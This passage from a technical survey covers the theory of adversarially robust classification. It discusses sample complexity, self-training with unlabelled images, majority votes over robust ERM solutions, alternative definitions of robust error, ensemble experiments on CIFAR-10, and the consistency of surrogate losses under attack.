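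A structural prior can also replace examples in the Gaussian model. The lower bound assumes that the coordinates of $\theta$ are drawn independently, so no coordinate gives information about another. Suppose instead that the coordinates come in blocks of ten and that $\theta$ is constant within each block, much as neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The learner can then average the weights within each block. In the worked example, averaging ten coordinates of one example reduces the noise exactly as much as averaging ten examples does, so one example gives about the robust error that previously required ten. If the assumption is false and the signs within a block alternate, averaging cancels the signal and the resulting classifier is useless.

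Convolutional networks need fewer examples in ordinary learning for a related reason. Cagnetta and colleagues describe inputs that are zero except for a single $+1$ or $-1$ at a random position, where the label is the sign of that entry. Rotating all the inputs does not change how a fully connected network trained by gradient descent behaves, so the network can use only the inner products between them. If a new input has its nonzero entry at a position that never appeared in training, its inner product with every training example is zero, so the network has to guess. It therefore needs at least $d/2$ examples to do well. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it can learn the rule from one example.

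### Images in 2018

Schmidt and colleagues tried the rounding idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They replaced the first layer of a small network with a fixed layer that cuts off pixel values near black and near white. The network then needed far fewer examples to reach a given robust accuracy. Even without adversarial training, it came close to the best robustness then known against perturbations of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The original network could have learned such a layer, so the change only narrowed the set of functions it could represent. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours vary continuously and so don't fit the prior that pixels are nearly black or white.

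Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment without the layer became a standard illustration of the data shortage. An adversarially trained network fitted the training set completely, even under attack, but its test accuracy was about 87% on clean images and only 47% on attacked ones, measured with PGD. The 47% was the best published result in 2018, and later models trained on far more images have done much better. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% and nearly the same in training and testing. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes, reaching any given test accuracy took many more images under attack than without. On SVHN, the house-number set, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

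A network that is robust on its training images but not on new ones has failed to generalise. This rules out the explanations that the network was too small or that the attack used in training was too weak for it to learn anything from. But the experiment does not show whether the network had too few images or used them poorly. Another learner might have got more robustness from the same 50,000 training images, as Wei and colleagues hope.

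### Inputs without labels

Two papers from 2019 found that the extra examples do not need labels. Carmon and colleagues analysed self-training, which has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled ones.
3. Train the final classifier on these guessed labels.

In the Gaussian model with more noise, it takes $n_0$ labelled examples, rather than one, to bring the ordinary error down to a third. A robust error of 0.1% then takes $4\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many labelled examples. Self-training reaches the same robust error with $n_0$ labelled examples and $288\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many unlabelled inputs. This increases the number of inputs needed for robustness by a constant factor of 72, but requires no more labels than ordinary learning.

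Labels are good enough even when a third of them are wrong. A right label adds a copy of $\theta$ to the sum and a wrong one subtracts it, so the average still points towards $\theta$ at about a third of its full length, and the noise around it shrinks as inputs accumulate. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved the matching result for the original, less noisy model: one labelled example and on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones give a robust error of 1%. In the worked example, which is the simplest case, the classifier from one labelled example is wrong less than once in a billion, so it will label nine further inputs correctly, and the ten together do what ten labelled examples would.

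Uesato and colleagues also explain why this might carry over to images. Under attack, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 13 percentage points of accuracy to errors it already made on unperturbed images and another 41 to predictions that changed within the perturbation set. TRADES can measure this second part of the risk without labels.

On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was picked. They used an ordinary network to guess the labels, then trained the final network with the TRADES loss. Accuracy under a tuned PGD attack rose from 55.4% for TRADES alone to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. SVHN comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, so they could directly test how much the labels matter.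 At a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with the images but not their labels, and 86.4% with both.

Uesato and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels hidden. With 4,000 labelled images, accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images were labelled too. Accuracy under attack fell by less than ten points even when half of the guessed labels were wrong.

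The theory assumes that unlabelled inputs come from the same two classes. Carmon and colleagues calculated that if only a fraction $\alpha$ of them do and the rest are noise, the number of relevant inputs required grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$. The total therefore grows by $1/\alpha^2$, so a collection that is half irrelevant has to be four times as large. Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem when they ranked web images by how confidently an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified them. Training with the top 200,000 gave 53.4% accuracy under a strong attack called MultiTargeted, slightly above TRADES at 52.6%, but training with the top 500,000 gave only 49.0%. They attributed the drop to the many images that belonged to none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues may have avoided the problem at the same size because they trained their selecting network to recognise an eleventh class,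 "not CIFAR-10".

These results show that robustness needs many inputs, but only a few of them need labels. Both methods still minimise a sum with one term per image, so they achieved the improvement entirely within ERM.

### When more data hurts

Extra data can also hurt robustly trained models on clean inputs, at least relative to ordinarily trained ones. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for Gaussian and Bernoulli data that the gap in clean error between the two can widen as the training set grows. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) argues that the robust model's clean loss can itself increase. Neither result shows that robust error rises with more data.

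Their Gaussian setting uses the loss $-y\langle w,x\rangle$ and limits each weight to between $-W$ and $W$. Robust training then chooses each weight separately to maximise $wu-\epsilon|w|$, where $u$ is the sample average of $yx$ in that coordinate. If $|u|>\epsilon$, the best weight is $W$ with the sign of $u$. Otherwise it is zero, because the adversary could more than cancel the coordinate's contribution. Some coordinates may have a true mean that is positive but smaller than $\epsilon$. In a small sample, $u$ will sometimes exceed $\epsilon$ by chance for such a coordinate, and robust training keeps a weight that helps on clean inputs. In a large sample, $u$ is close to its true mean, so robust training sets the weight to zero and loses that benefit. Ordinary training keeps the weight throughout, so the gap between the two on clean inputs widens as the sample grows.

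Min and colleagues' proof contains a mistake at this point. When a coordinate has a small $u$, their formula gives it the full weight $W$ with the wrong sign, although a weight of zero has a lower worst-case loss. With the correct weights, the clean loss still eventually rises with more data if $\epsilon$ is larger than the true means, so the main effect remains. For a slightly weaker adversary, they derive a "double descent", where the loss falls, rises and falls again, but with the correct weights it only falls. Their simulations with the 0-1 loss, which do not use the formula, still show a rise followed by a fall for $\epsilon$ between 0.7 and 1.0, with signal and noise both of size 1.

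Their second construction uses the 0-1 loss and is easier to picture. Points sit in pairs at sites along a line, the positive one at height $\mu$ and the negative one at $-\mu$. The classifier sets a boundary height at each site, and a tie-breaking rule keeps it as close to zero as the training data allow. At a site with no training examples, the boundary is zero and both points are on the correct side. Suppose the sample then includes the positive point, and $\epsilon$ is larger than $2\mu$. Robust training protects that point by moving the boundary below $\mu-\epsilon$, which is lower than $-\mu$, so the negative point is now on the wrong side. Every new site in the sample adds such an error, so more data always increases the clean error. If $\epsilon$ is below $2\mu$, there are no errors.

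In this construction the adversary can move an example past its counterpart in the other class, so no classifier can be robust on both. People have no trouble with images perturbed by 8/255, so this limit does not apply to image classification as a whole. Individual features may still be weaker than the perturbation, and robust training will then discard them, however useful they are on clean images.

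### What the second premise may claim

The Gaussian lower bound contradicts Wei and colleagues' premise for the distributions it covers, because it holds for every way of choosing a classifier from samples, including minimising a loss over neighbours. ERM also does reasonably well on these distributions. Among all weight vectors of the same length, the average of $yx$ minimises the average of the loss $-y\langle w,x\rangle$, so it is an ERM solution. The number of examples it needs is within a factor of order $\log d$ of the best possible.

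In the same model, relations between examples may add little. In the worked example, two inputs of the same class are about 566 apart and two of opposite classes about 600, with a spread of roughly 4 in each case. The distance between two inputs therefore indicates almost perfectly whether they share a class. But the learner needed more inputs, not more labels, to average out the noise in its weights. A learner can always ignore the labels it has, so the lower bound applies to the total number of inputs, labelled or not, and knowing which inputs are neighbours cannot reduce it.

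How well this result applies to real images depends on how closely they resemble the model. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers on data and robustness and found that most of the formal derivations use simple synthetic distributions of this sort, with assumptions that real datasets do not meet. Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons the result might not hold for images. The noise may be smaller than in their model, or an algorithm may work for the $\theta$ that real data have while failing for most others. Such an algorithm would need prior information about $\theta$, and they suggest that adding more of it could make classifiers more robust.

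The premise is therefore defensible only for some distributions, where robustness requires extra examples for every algorithm without built-in knowledge of the distribution, not just for ERM. A prior can reduce the number of examples needed if it supplies knowledge that they would otherwise have to provide, as rounding does for binary data and block averaging does for a $\theta$ that varies slowly. A neighbour penalty would have to do the same for images. ERM could still be worse than other learners on other distributions, since bounds that hold for every distribution at once depend on the class of classifiers, and in that setting the choice of learner can matter a great deal.

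## Whether one minimiser is enough

On Gaussian data, ERM needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the best possible learner, but on other data it can do far worse. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a very simple class of classifiers for which no number of examples is enough for robust ERM, or for any other method that picks a single classifier from the class. Two papers from August and September 2026 proved that a majority vote among robust ERM solutions removes the problem and needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

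### Learning under every distribution

These results concern guarantees that hold for every distribution. The learner knows the class of classifiers and the perturbation set $\mathcal U(x)$ of each input $x$, and it receives $n$ i.i.d. examples with labels $+1$ or $-1$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its output must have a robust risk within $\beta$ of the lowest in the class. The problem is *realizable* if some member of the class has a robust risk of zero, and *agnostic* if the learner cannot assume this.

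The VC dimension $d$ measures the richness of the class. It is the largest number of points that the class's members can label in every possible way. (From here on, $D$ is the number of coordinates, which was $d$ in the Gaussian model.) For example, the rules that answer "positive" for every number above some threshold have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but no threshold makes the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The best learners then need on the order of $d/\beta$ examples in the realizable case and $d/\beta^2$ in the agnostic one, and ERM comes close to that.

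A *proper* learner must output a member of the hypothesis class, while an *improper* learner may output something else, such as a majority vote among several members. Adversarial training is proper because it returns one network of the chosen architecture. ERM is also proper, which is why requiring a proper learner does little harm in ordinary learning.

### A class whose members hide their errors

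The construction uses $3m$ inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap, all with correct label $+1$. Each classifier in the class labels every point $+1$, including the $3m$ inputs, except for $m$ hidden points that it labels $-1$. These points lie in the perturbation sets of $m$ different inputs, so the classifier is robust only at the other $2m$. The class has one classifier for each way of choosing the $m$ inputs, and no two classifiers share a hidden point.

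This class has VC dimension 1. Two points can both get the label $-1$ only if they are hidden points of the same classifier, and then every other classifier labels both $+1$. So no pair of points gets all four combinations of labels.

Now let the data come from only $2m$ of the inputs, each equally likely. One classifier has all its hidden points near the other $m$ inputs, so its robust risk is zero, but the learner doesn't know which $2m$ inputs occur. With $m=1{,}000$, a sample of 1,000 examples contains about 787 different inputs. Any classifier whose hidden points are all near the 2,213 unseen inputs has a robust training error of zero, and the sample gives no reason to prefer one of these classifiers to another. About 1,213 of the unseen inputs are among the 2,000 that can occur, so a typical choice is non-robust at about 548 of those 2,000. This classifier makes no errors on clean inputs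 or attacked training examples, but its robust risk is 27%.

Montasser and colleagues prove that no proper learner can avoid this. For each one, some choice of the $2m$ inputs makes its expected robust risk after $m$ examples at least 1/4, and its robust risk then exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The uniform convergence that would justify robust ERM does not hold. The class is as simple as possible when we count ordinary errors but very rich when we count robust ones, because its members can be non-robust at any $m$ of the $3m$ inputs.

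More data helps on any one of these distributions, because a learner that has seen all 2,000 inputs can identify the right classifier. The 2019 paper therefore merges such classes for all values of $m$ into one class, whose VC dimension is still 1, so that for every $n$ there is a distribution on which $n$ examples are too few. Yet the rule that always predicts $+1$ has a robust risk of zero on all of these distributions. A proper learner cannot output this rule because every member of the class has hidden errors.

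### The first improper learner

Montasser and colleagues also gave an improper learner that succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. It runs robust ERM on all subsets of about $d$ training examples, then combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which builds a vote step by step and gives more weight to cases the vote still gets wrong. These cases are all perturbations of all training examples, which the learner reduces to a finite list by merging those that the classifiers treat alike. In the realizable case, the finished vote is right on every perturbation of every training example.

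The vote also does well on new examples because it depends on only a small part of the sample. If $k$ of the $n$ examples are enough to reconstruct a classifier that is robust on all the others, its robust risk is at most

$$\frac{k\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

Each voter comes from about $d$ examples, so we still need to count the voters. Their number depends on the dual VC dimension $d^*$, which exchanges the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class whose outputs form every possible pattern of $+1$ and $-1$ as the input varies. For linear classifiers $d^*$ is about the same as $d$, but for some classes it is $2^{d+1}-1$.

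The 2019 learner needs on the order of $d\,d^*/\beta$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $d=20$, $d^*$ can exceed two million, so a problem that needs $20/\beta$ examples in ordinary learning might need $(42\text{ million})/\beta$ under attack. The number of calls to robust ERM grows like $n^d$, which makes the method impractical.

### Bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a much simpler way to build a vote. It trains many classifiers, each on a bootstrap sample drawn at random from the training set with replacement, and combines their predictions by vote. In each sample, some examples appear several times and about 37% not at all. Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 for ordinary learning, and *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) applies it to robust ERM. In the realizable case, the vote's robust risk is at most a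 constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, so the number of examples needed grows linearly with $d$ instead of exponentially.

A vote helps because the adversary has to fool about half of its members with the same altered input. Write $\hat f_S$ for the robust ERM solution on a random sample $S$ and compare

$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\,\mathbb{E}_S\max_{Z\in\mathcal U(X)}\mathbf 1\{\hat f_S(Z)\neq Y\}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\max_{Z\in\mathcal U(X)}\Pr_S\big[\hat f_S(Z)\neq Y\big].$$

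When we measure the expected robust risk of a single solution, the adversary chooses $Z$ after seeing the classifier. Montasser shows that this risk need not shrink at all as $n$ grows, but that the expected risk is of order $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, if the adversary must commit to one $Z$ against the whole population of classifiers.

A fixed attack assigns one perturbation to each input independently of the sample, so classifying the perturbed inputs is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most $d$. Robust ERM makes no training errors on this problem, so the classical bounds apply. The worst attack chosen in advance against the population of classifiers is a fixed attack of this kind.

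### Why the hidden errors cancel

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently obtained the same realizable bound in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Their version uses a coin toss to decide whether each example enters a subsample, and in principle the vote is taken over all $2^n$ subsets. This version is easy to follow on the class with hidden errors.

A majority vote of any three different members of that class makes no errors, because no two members share a hidden point and so at least two of the three output $+1$ at every point. However, robust ERM might return the same member on most of the subsets, and then the vote would make the same errors as that member. A short counting argument bounds how often this can happen.

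Suppose we leave out one of $n$ examples, $x_i$, run robust ERM on every subset of the others, and take a majority vote of the resulting predictors. If the vote fails at some perturbation $z_i$ of $x_i$, robust ERM must have returned the only member of the class that errs at $z_i$ on at least half of the subsets without $x_i$, and so on at least a quarter of all subsets of the full sample. At most four members can be that common. Robust ERM returns a member only on subsets that omit every example where it is non-robust, so a member that is non-robust at three examples could appear on at most an eighth of the subsets. Each of these common members is therefore non-robust at no more than two of the $n$ examples.

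So if we leave out each of the $n$ examples in turn and train on the rest, the vote fails on the missing example at most eight times, however many inputs and classifiers there are. The share of failures is an unbiased estimate of the robust risk after training on $n-1$ examples. A vote trained on 1,000 examples therefore has an expected robust risk of at most 8/1,001, or 0.8%, compared with 27% for the single classifier above. A single robust ERM solution can fail all $n$ times, because robust ERM may choose a different classifier each time, one that is non-robust at the missing example and at no other.

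### The counting proof in general

In other classes, many members may err at the same point, so Hanneke and Shaeiri count patterns of errors instead of members. Let $q$ be the number of failures when each example is left out in turn, and for each failure let $z_i$ be a perturbation at which the vote without example $i$ fails.

1. For each failure, at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that errs at $z_i$, by the same argument as before. A classifier from a random subset therefore errs, on average, at $q/4$ or more of the $q$ points.
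2. No classifier can err at more than $q$ points. For the average to reach $q/4$, at least 1/16 of the subsets must produce classifiers that err at $q/5$ points or more.
3. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of right and wrong answers on $q\ge d$ points. Some single pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least a fraction $1/\big(16(eq/d)^d\big)$ of all subsets.
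4. Robust ERM is right at $z_i$ whenever example $i$ is in its subset. Every subset behind this pattern must therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets do.

Steps 3 and 4 together give

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails when $q$ is large. For instance, it fails when $d=1$ and $q=60$, since the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. In general $q\le 60d$, and after $n$ examples the expected robust risk is at most $60d/(n+1)$. The argument does not depend on the shape or size of the perturbation set.

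In the agnostic case step 4 breaks down, because robust ERM may err on its own training examples. A fixed majority rule is then too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the share of votes for each label and choose the cut-off on examples that they have held back. If $R^*$ is the lowest robust risk in the class, the vote exceeds it by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^*(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

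No learner can have a better rate, because robust learning is ordinary learning when the adversary can change nothing, and matching lower bounds exist for ordinary learning. Montasser's agnostic bound has extra logarithmic factors.

### How many classifiers have to vote

Training all $2^n$ classifiers is infeasible, but Montasser proves that a random sample of about $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$ of them is enough. The sample's vote has to stay close to the full vote at every input the adversary might choose, and the dual VC dimension $d^*$ determines how many classifiers that takes.

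In ordinary learning, three ERM solutions are enough for an optimal vote, but under attack the number needed must sometimes grow with $d^*$. Montasser constructs classes with $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ for which every learner that calls robust ERM at most $d^*-1$ times has robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some distribution, however many examples it has. For $d=10$, even 2,046 calls can be too few. With so few classifiers, there are always two inputs with opposite correct labels that every returned classifier labels the same way, so no combination of their answers can separate the two. The construction also scrambles the input space so that the sample does not reveal which of the two is positive.

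These classes are extreme. For feed-forward networks whose units switch on at a threshold, $d^*$ is at most polynomial in $d$.

### The Gaussian lower bound again

Under the 2026 theorems, robust learning needs no more samples than standard learning. This does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian lower bound, because the theorems compare the number of samples each kind of learning needs on its own worst-case distribution. Linear classifiers on $D$ coordinates have a VC dimension of $D$, or $D+1$ if the boundary need not pass through the origin.

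| Examples needed, up to constants and logarithms | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes, best algorithm | 1 | $\epsilon^2\sqrt D$ |
| Worst realizable distribution, linear classifiers | $D/\beta$ | $D/\beta$ |

For some distributions, linear classification needs on the order of $D/\beta$ examples even without an adversary, and requiring robustness does not raise this worst-case number. Gaussian data require far fewer examples, but the reduction is larger for ordinary classification than for robust classification. With $D=10{,}000$ and a target of $\beta=1\%$, the general guarantee requires a million examples times a constant, while ten were enough in the worked example with these dimensions.

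### What has to change in robust ERM

The 2019 theorem partly supports Wei and colleagues' complaint, since it shows that robust ERM can fail where another learner succeeds. But the successful learner keeps everything they object to: its examples are i.i.d., each voter minimises an average with one worst-case loss per example, and it never compares one training example with another. It drops only the requirement to output a single member of the class.

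LSP's neighbour penalty changes which network training selects, but the result is still one network of the given architecture. LSP is therefore a proper learner, and the 2019 theorem covers all proper learners, whatever loss they use. On the class with hidden errors, LSP would fail just as adversarial training does. Smoothing a classifier's predictions over a small region would remove hidden errors at isolated points, but the smoothed classifier lies outside the class too.

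Montasser (2023) also argues, in the dissertation *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, that robust learning has to go beyond empirical risk minimisation. The wording resembles Wei and colleagues' title from the same year, but Montasser's objection concerns proper learning and uniform convergence rather than relations between examples.

### From VC classes to networks

We cannot learn much from the theorems about the networks that people train in practice. A network's VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. ResNet-18, a common choice for CIFAR-10, has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If $d$ is roughly the number of weights, the bound $60d/n$ is about 13,000, although a risk cannot exceed 1. Classical bounds for clean accuracy are just as uninformative here, but we still cannot use the robust theory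 to predict whether voting will help.

It is also unclear whether a single network is at a disadvantage, because Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting class of neural networks shows the gap between proper and improper learners. Relaxing the standard for success does not always remove the gap. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2025 proof that proper learners can fail even when they only have to match the best classifier under a larger perturbation set.

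Finite precision weakens the impossibility result, because the construction behind it needs unlimited hidden points. If every input has at most $k$ perturbations, a single robust ERM solution learns with about $d\log k/\beta$ examples, up to further logarithms. Montasser credits this result to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and at 8/255 each can take at most 17 levels, so the image has at most $17^{3072}$ altered versions. The logarithm of that number is about 8,700. For digital images, a vote could therefore reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of several thousand at most.

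Robust ERM is another obstacle, because the counting proof requires each voter to be right on every perturbation of its own training examples. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network suggests that this may hold approximately, but PGD cannot prove that it holds exactly.

### A different definition of a robust error

All of this assumes that an altered input should keep the original's label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call this the "constant in the ball" definition in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. They prefer an "exact in the ball" definition, which requires the classifier to give the altered input its own correct label, even if that differs from the original's. The results are very different under this definition.

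Suppose inputs are strings of bits and the adversary may flip one bit. The correct label is either the first bit or the second, and in the data these two bits are always equal, so the learner cannot tell from any sample which rule is correct. Once the adversary flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any answer is wrong under one of them. The learner's robust risk is therefore at least 1/2 under one of the two rules, and neither a vote nor more data can change this. Gourdeau and colleagues show that under this definition of robust risk, only trivial classes, with at most two rules that disagree on every input, are learnable for all distributions from a sample of polynomial size.

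Robust learning can be too hard even when the inputs are uniformly distributed. Suppose a string's label is positive if 20 particular bits are all 1. A random string satisfies this about once in a million times, so a sample of several thousand will almost certainly contain only negative examples and won't show which bits matter. But an adversary who can flip ten bits can make 59% of random strings positive. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that the number of examples needed for rules of this kind grows exponentially with the number of bits the adversary can flip.

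For photographs at 8/255 the two definitions agree, because people give the altered image the same label as the original. Each training label is then correct throughout the perturbation set around its example. The 2026 theorems rely on this weak structural prior, as does all adversarial training. Without it, robust learning goes from requiring nothing extra to being impossible from random examples, even for very simple classes. A different kind of data can make up for the loss, since a learner that can query the label of any input it chooses can learn the 20-bit rule exactly.

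### Experiments with several trained networks

Combining adversarially trained networks has produced modest gains in experiments. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tested ensembles of three networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*. They used TRADES, plain PGD training and MART, a method related to TRADES that considers whether the network classifies an example correctly.

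| Networks | How they combine | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One TRADES network | | 54.1% |
| Three TRADES networks | sum of scores | 56.4% |
| One MART network | | 54.9% |
| Three MART networks | sum of scores | 55.7% |
| TRADES, MART and PGD | sum of scores | 51.9% |
| TRADES, MART and PGD | majority vote | 57.3% |
| Best three of seven methods | majority vote | 59.8% |

Adding up the scores of networks trained by three different methods gave worse results, because the PGD-trained network was often wrong with high confidence and outweighed the other two. A majority vote limits each network to one vote. Devvrit and colleagues also found that the perturbations that fool different networks pointed in less similar directions when the training methods differed. This fits the theory, in which voting works to the extent that no single perturbation fools most of the networks.

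A vote has no gradient, so a poorly designed attack would overestimate its robustness. Devvrit and colleagues therefore designed attacks for votes and used them to measure robust accuracy. One of these attacks repeatedly targets the least confident network among those that are still correct. At the time, the best published network trained without extra data had 56.2% robust accuracy, and the best vote improved on it by less than four points. Carmon and colleagues had gained seven points by adding unlabelled images, although they measured that gain with PGD.

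*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) comes closer to the quantity in Montasser's proof. It describes ensembles of up to eight small networks, adversarially trained from different random starting weights, each with a robust accuracy of about 62% against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The system picks one network at random for each input, so the adversary must choose a perturbation before knowing which network will be used. Robust accuracy rose with the number of networks.

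An ensemble also has more weights than a single network, and the extra size alone might explain the gain. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) controlled for this and found adversarially trained ensembles more robust than single networks with the same number of parameters or the same computation. Ensembles can also recover clean accuracy. In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020), an ensemble of eight networks trained against perturbations of length 0.22 matched the robust accuracy of a single network trained against 0.5, and each of the eight was substantially more accurate on clean images than that network.

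*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) uses bagging in the strict sense, with decision trees that detect network intrusions. Ensembles of adversarially trained trees, built by bagging and boosting, cut the attack success rate from 25% to 3%. However, these attacks were made for other models, and an attack made for the ensemble itself would be a harder test.

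The networks within the CIFAR-10 ensembles of Devvrit and colleagues, and within the randomised ensembles, differ in their starting weights or training methods. The theorems require voters trained on different random parts of the data, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether this would make adversarially trained networks generalise better. Each voter would train on only about half of the images, which lowers robust accuracy, so voting would have to make up that loss before it could improve on a single network trained on all of them.

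## Failures that more data does not cure

A single robust ERM solution can fail on some hypothesis classes however many examples it gets, and voting among several predictors fixes this. Adversarial training has other faults that can persist even with unlimited data. The smooth loss may be a poor proxy for the number of errors, the network may be too small to fit its labels smoothly, or gradient descent may converge to a fragile network when a robust one would fit equally well. A structural prior might help with some of these problems.

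### A low loss with a high error

The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train on it and uses a smooth substitute. With two classes, the substitute has the form $\phi(yf(x))$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $f(x)$ is the model's score. The first term of TRADES has this form, and so does the cross-entropy, with $\phi(t)=\ln(1+e^{-t})$. The cross-entropy is convex, meaning that its average over two scores is never below its value at their midpoint.

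A substitute loss is *consistent* if driving its risk to its lowest possible value always does the same for the error rate. In ordinary classification, a differentiable convex loss only has to slope downward at zero to be consistent, because each input can be treated separately. If the positive label has probability $\eta$ at some input, the best score $t$ there minimises $\eta\phi(t)+(1-\eta)\phi(-t)$, and its sign matches the more likely label. At $\eta=1/2$, a score of zero is optimal for a convex loss. Its sign is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the error rate because either label is wrong half the time.

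When an adversary can alter inputs, an arbitrary choice of sign can greatly increase a classifier's risk. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution in this setting. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give a short version of the counterexample. Both classes are spread uniformly over the same ball of radius $R$, and the adversary can move an input by up to $2R$, so it can move any point of the ball to any other. A classifier that always answers "negative" has a robust risk of 1/2, which is the lowest possible.

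A classifier can have score $s$ at the centre of the ball and $-s$ everywhere else, for some tiny positive $s$. The adversary can then make it misclassify every example by keeping positive examples away from the centre and moving negative ones onto it. The worst-case loss on each example is $\phi(-s)$, which approaches the lowest possible value, $\phi(0)$, as $s$ shrinks. With cross-entropy and $s=0.001$, the loss is 0.6936, close to the minimum of 0.6931, but the robust risk is 1 instead of 1/2.

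Frank and Niles-Weed show that this is the only obstacle. A substitute is consistent under attack for every distribution exactly when

$$\inf_t \frac{\phi(t)+\phi(-t)}{2}<\phi(0).$$

In words, when both labels are equally likely, a nonzero score must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. No convex loss meets this condition, but the $\rho$-margin loss does. It is 1 for negative scores and falls linearly from 1 at zero to 0 at $\rho$, so a score of $\rho$ has an average loss of 1/2, while a score of zero has an average loss of 1. In the ball, the bad classifier has a loss of 1 and the constant score $-\rho$ has a loss of 1/2, so minimising the loss now favours the constant score.

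The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{t})$ fails the condition because its average over $t$ and $-t$ always equals its value at zero, 1/2. Shifting it sideways, to $1/(1+e^{t-\tau})$ with $\tau>0$, makes it pass. Meunier and colleagues had proposed such shifted losses but could prove only that they work at one input at a time. Under attack, this is weaker than consistency, because the best score at one input depends on the other inputs the adversary can reach.

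The $\rho$-margin loss is flat for negative scores, so its gradient is zero on the examples that the model already misclassifies under attack.

### Where convex losses still work

The ball is an unusual distribution, since its labels are coin tosses. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, asked which distributions cause the failure. If the inputs have a probability density, a typical convex loss works exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust risk is unique, apart from regions where its answer makes no difference to that risk.

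For two bell curves on a line with the same spread, centred at 0 and 2, convex losses are consistent for any perturbation below 1. At 1 or above, the adversary can shift one class onto the other, and always predicting positive does as well as always predicting negative. If the curves share a centre but differ in spread, convex losses are consistent for perturbations of any size. But Frank cites a distribution where convex losses are not consistent for any perturbation size above zero, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique. There is not yet a general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension.

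Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has zero robust risk, every loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also consistent under attack. Photographs perturbed by 8/255 come close to meeting this condition, because people still label them correctly.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) adds rates of convergence, and the rate in this case is simple to derive. If an attack breaks an example, the network gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the worst-case cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2\approx0.693$. The robust risk is therefore at most the average worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.693. An average of 0.07 on fresh images would guarantee a robust risk of about 10% or less. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network failed on 53% of attacked test images, so its average worst-case test loss must have been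 at least 0.37. Because the loss on new images was also high, substituting cross-entropy for the error rate does not explain the failure.

This argument requires a low loss on fresh examples, which a network of limited size may not be able to reach. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) examines such guarantees within a fixed class of classifiers and proves that, for most classes used in practice, convex and sigmoid losses admit no useful bound on excess robust error. These bounds must hold for every distribution, however, so awkward distributions like the ball are enough to rule them out.

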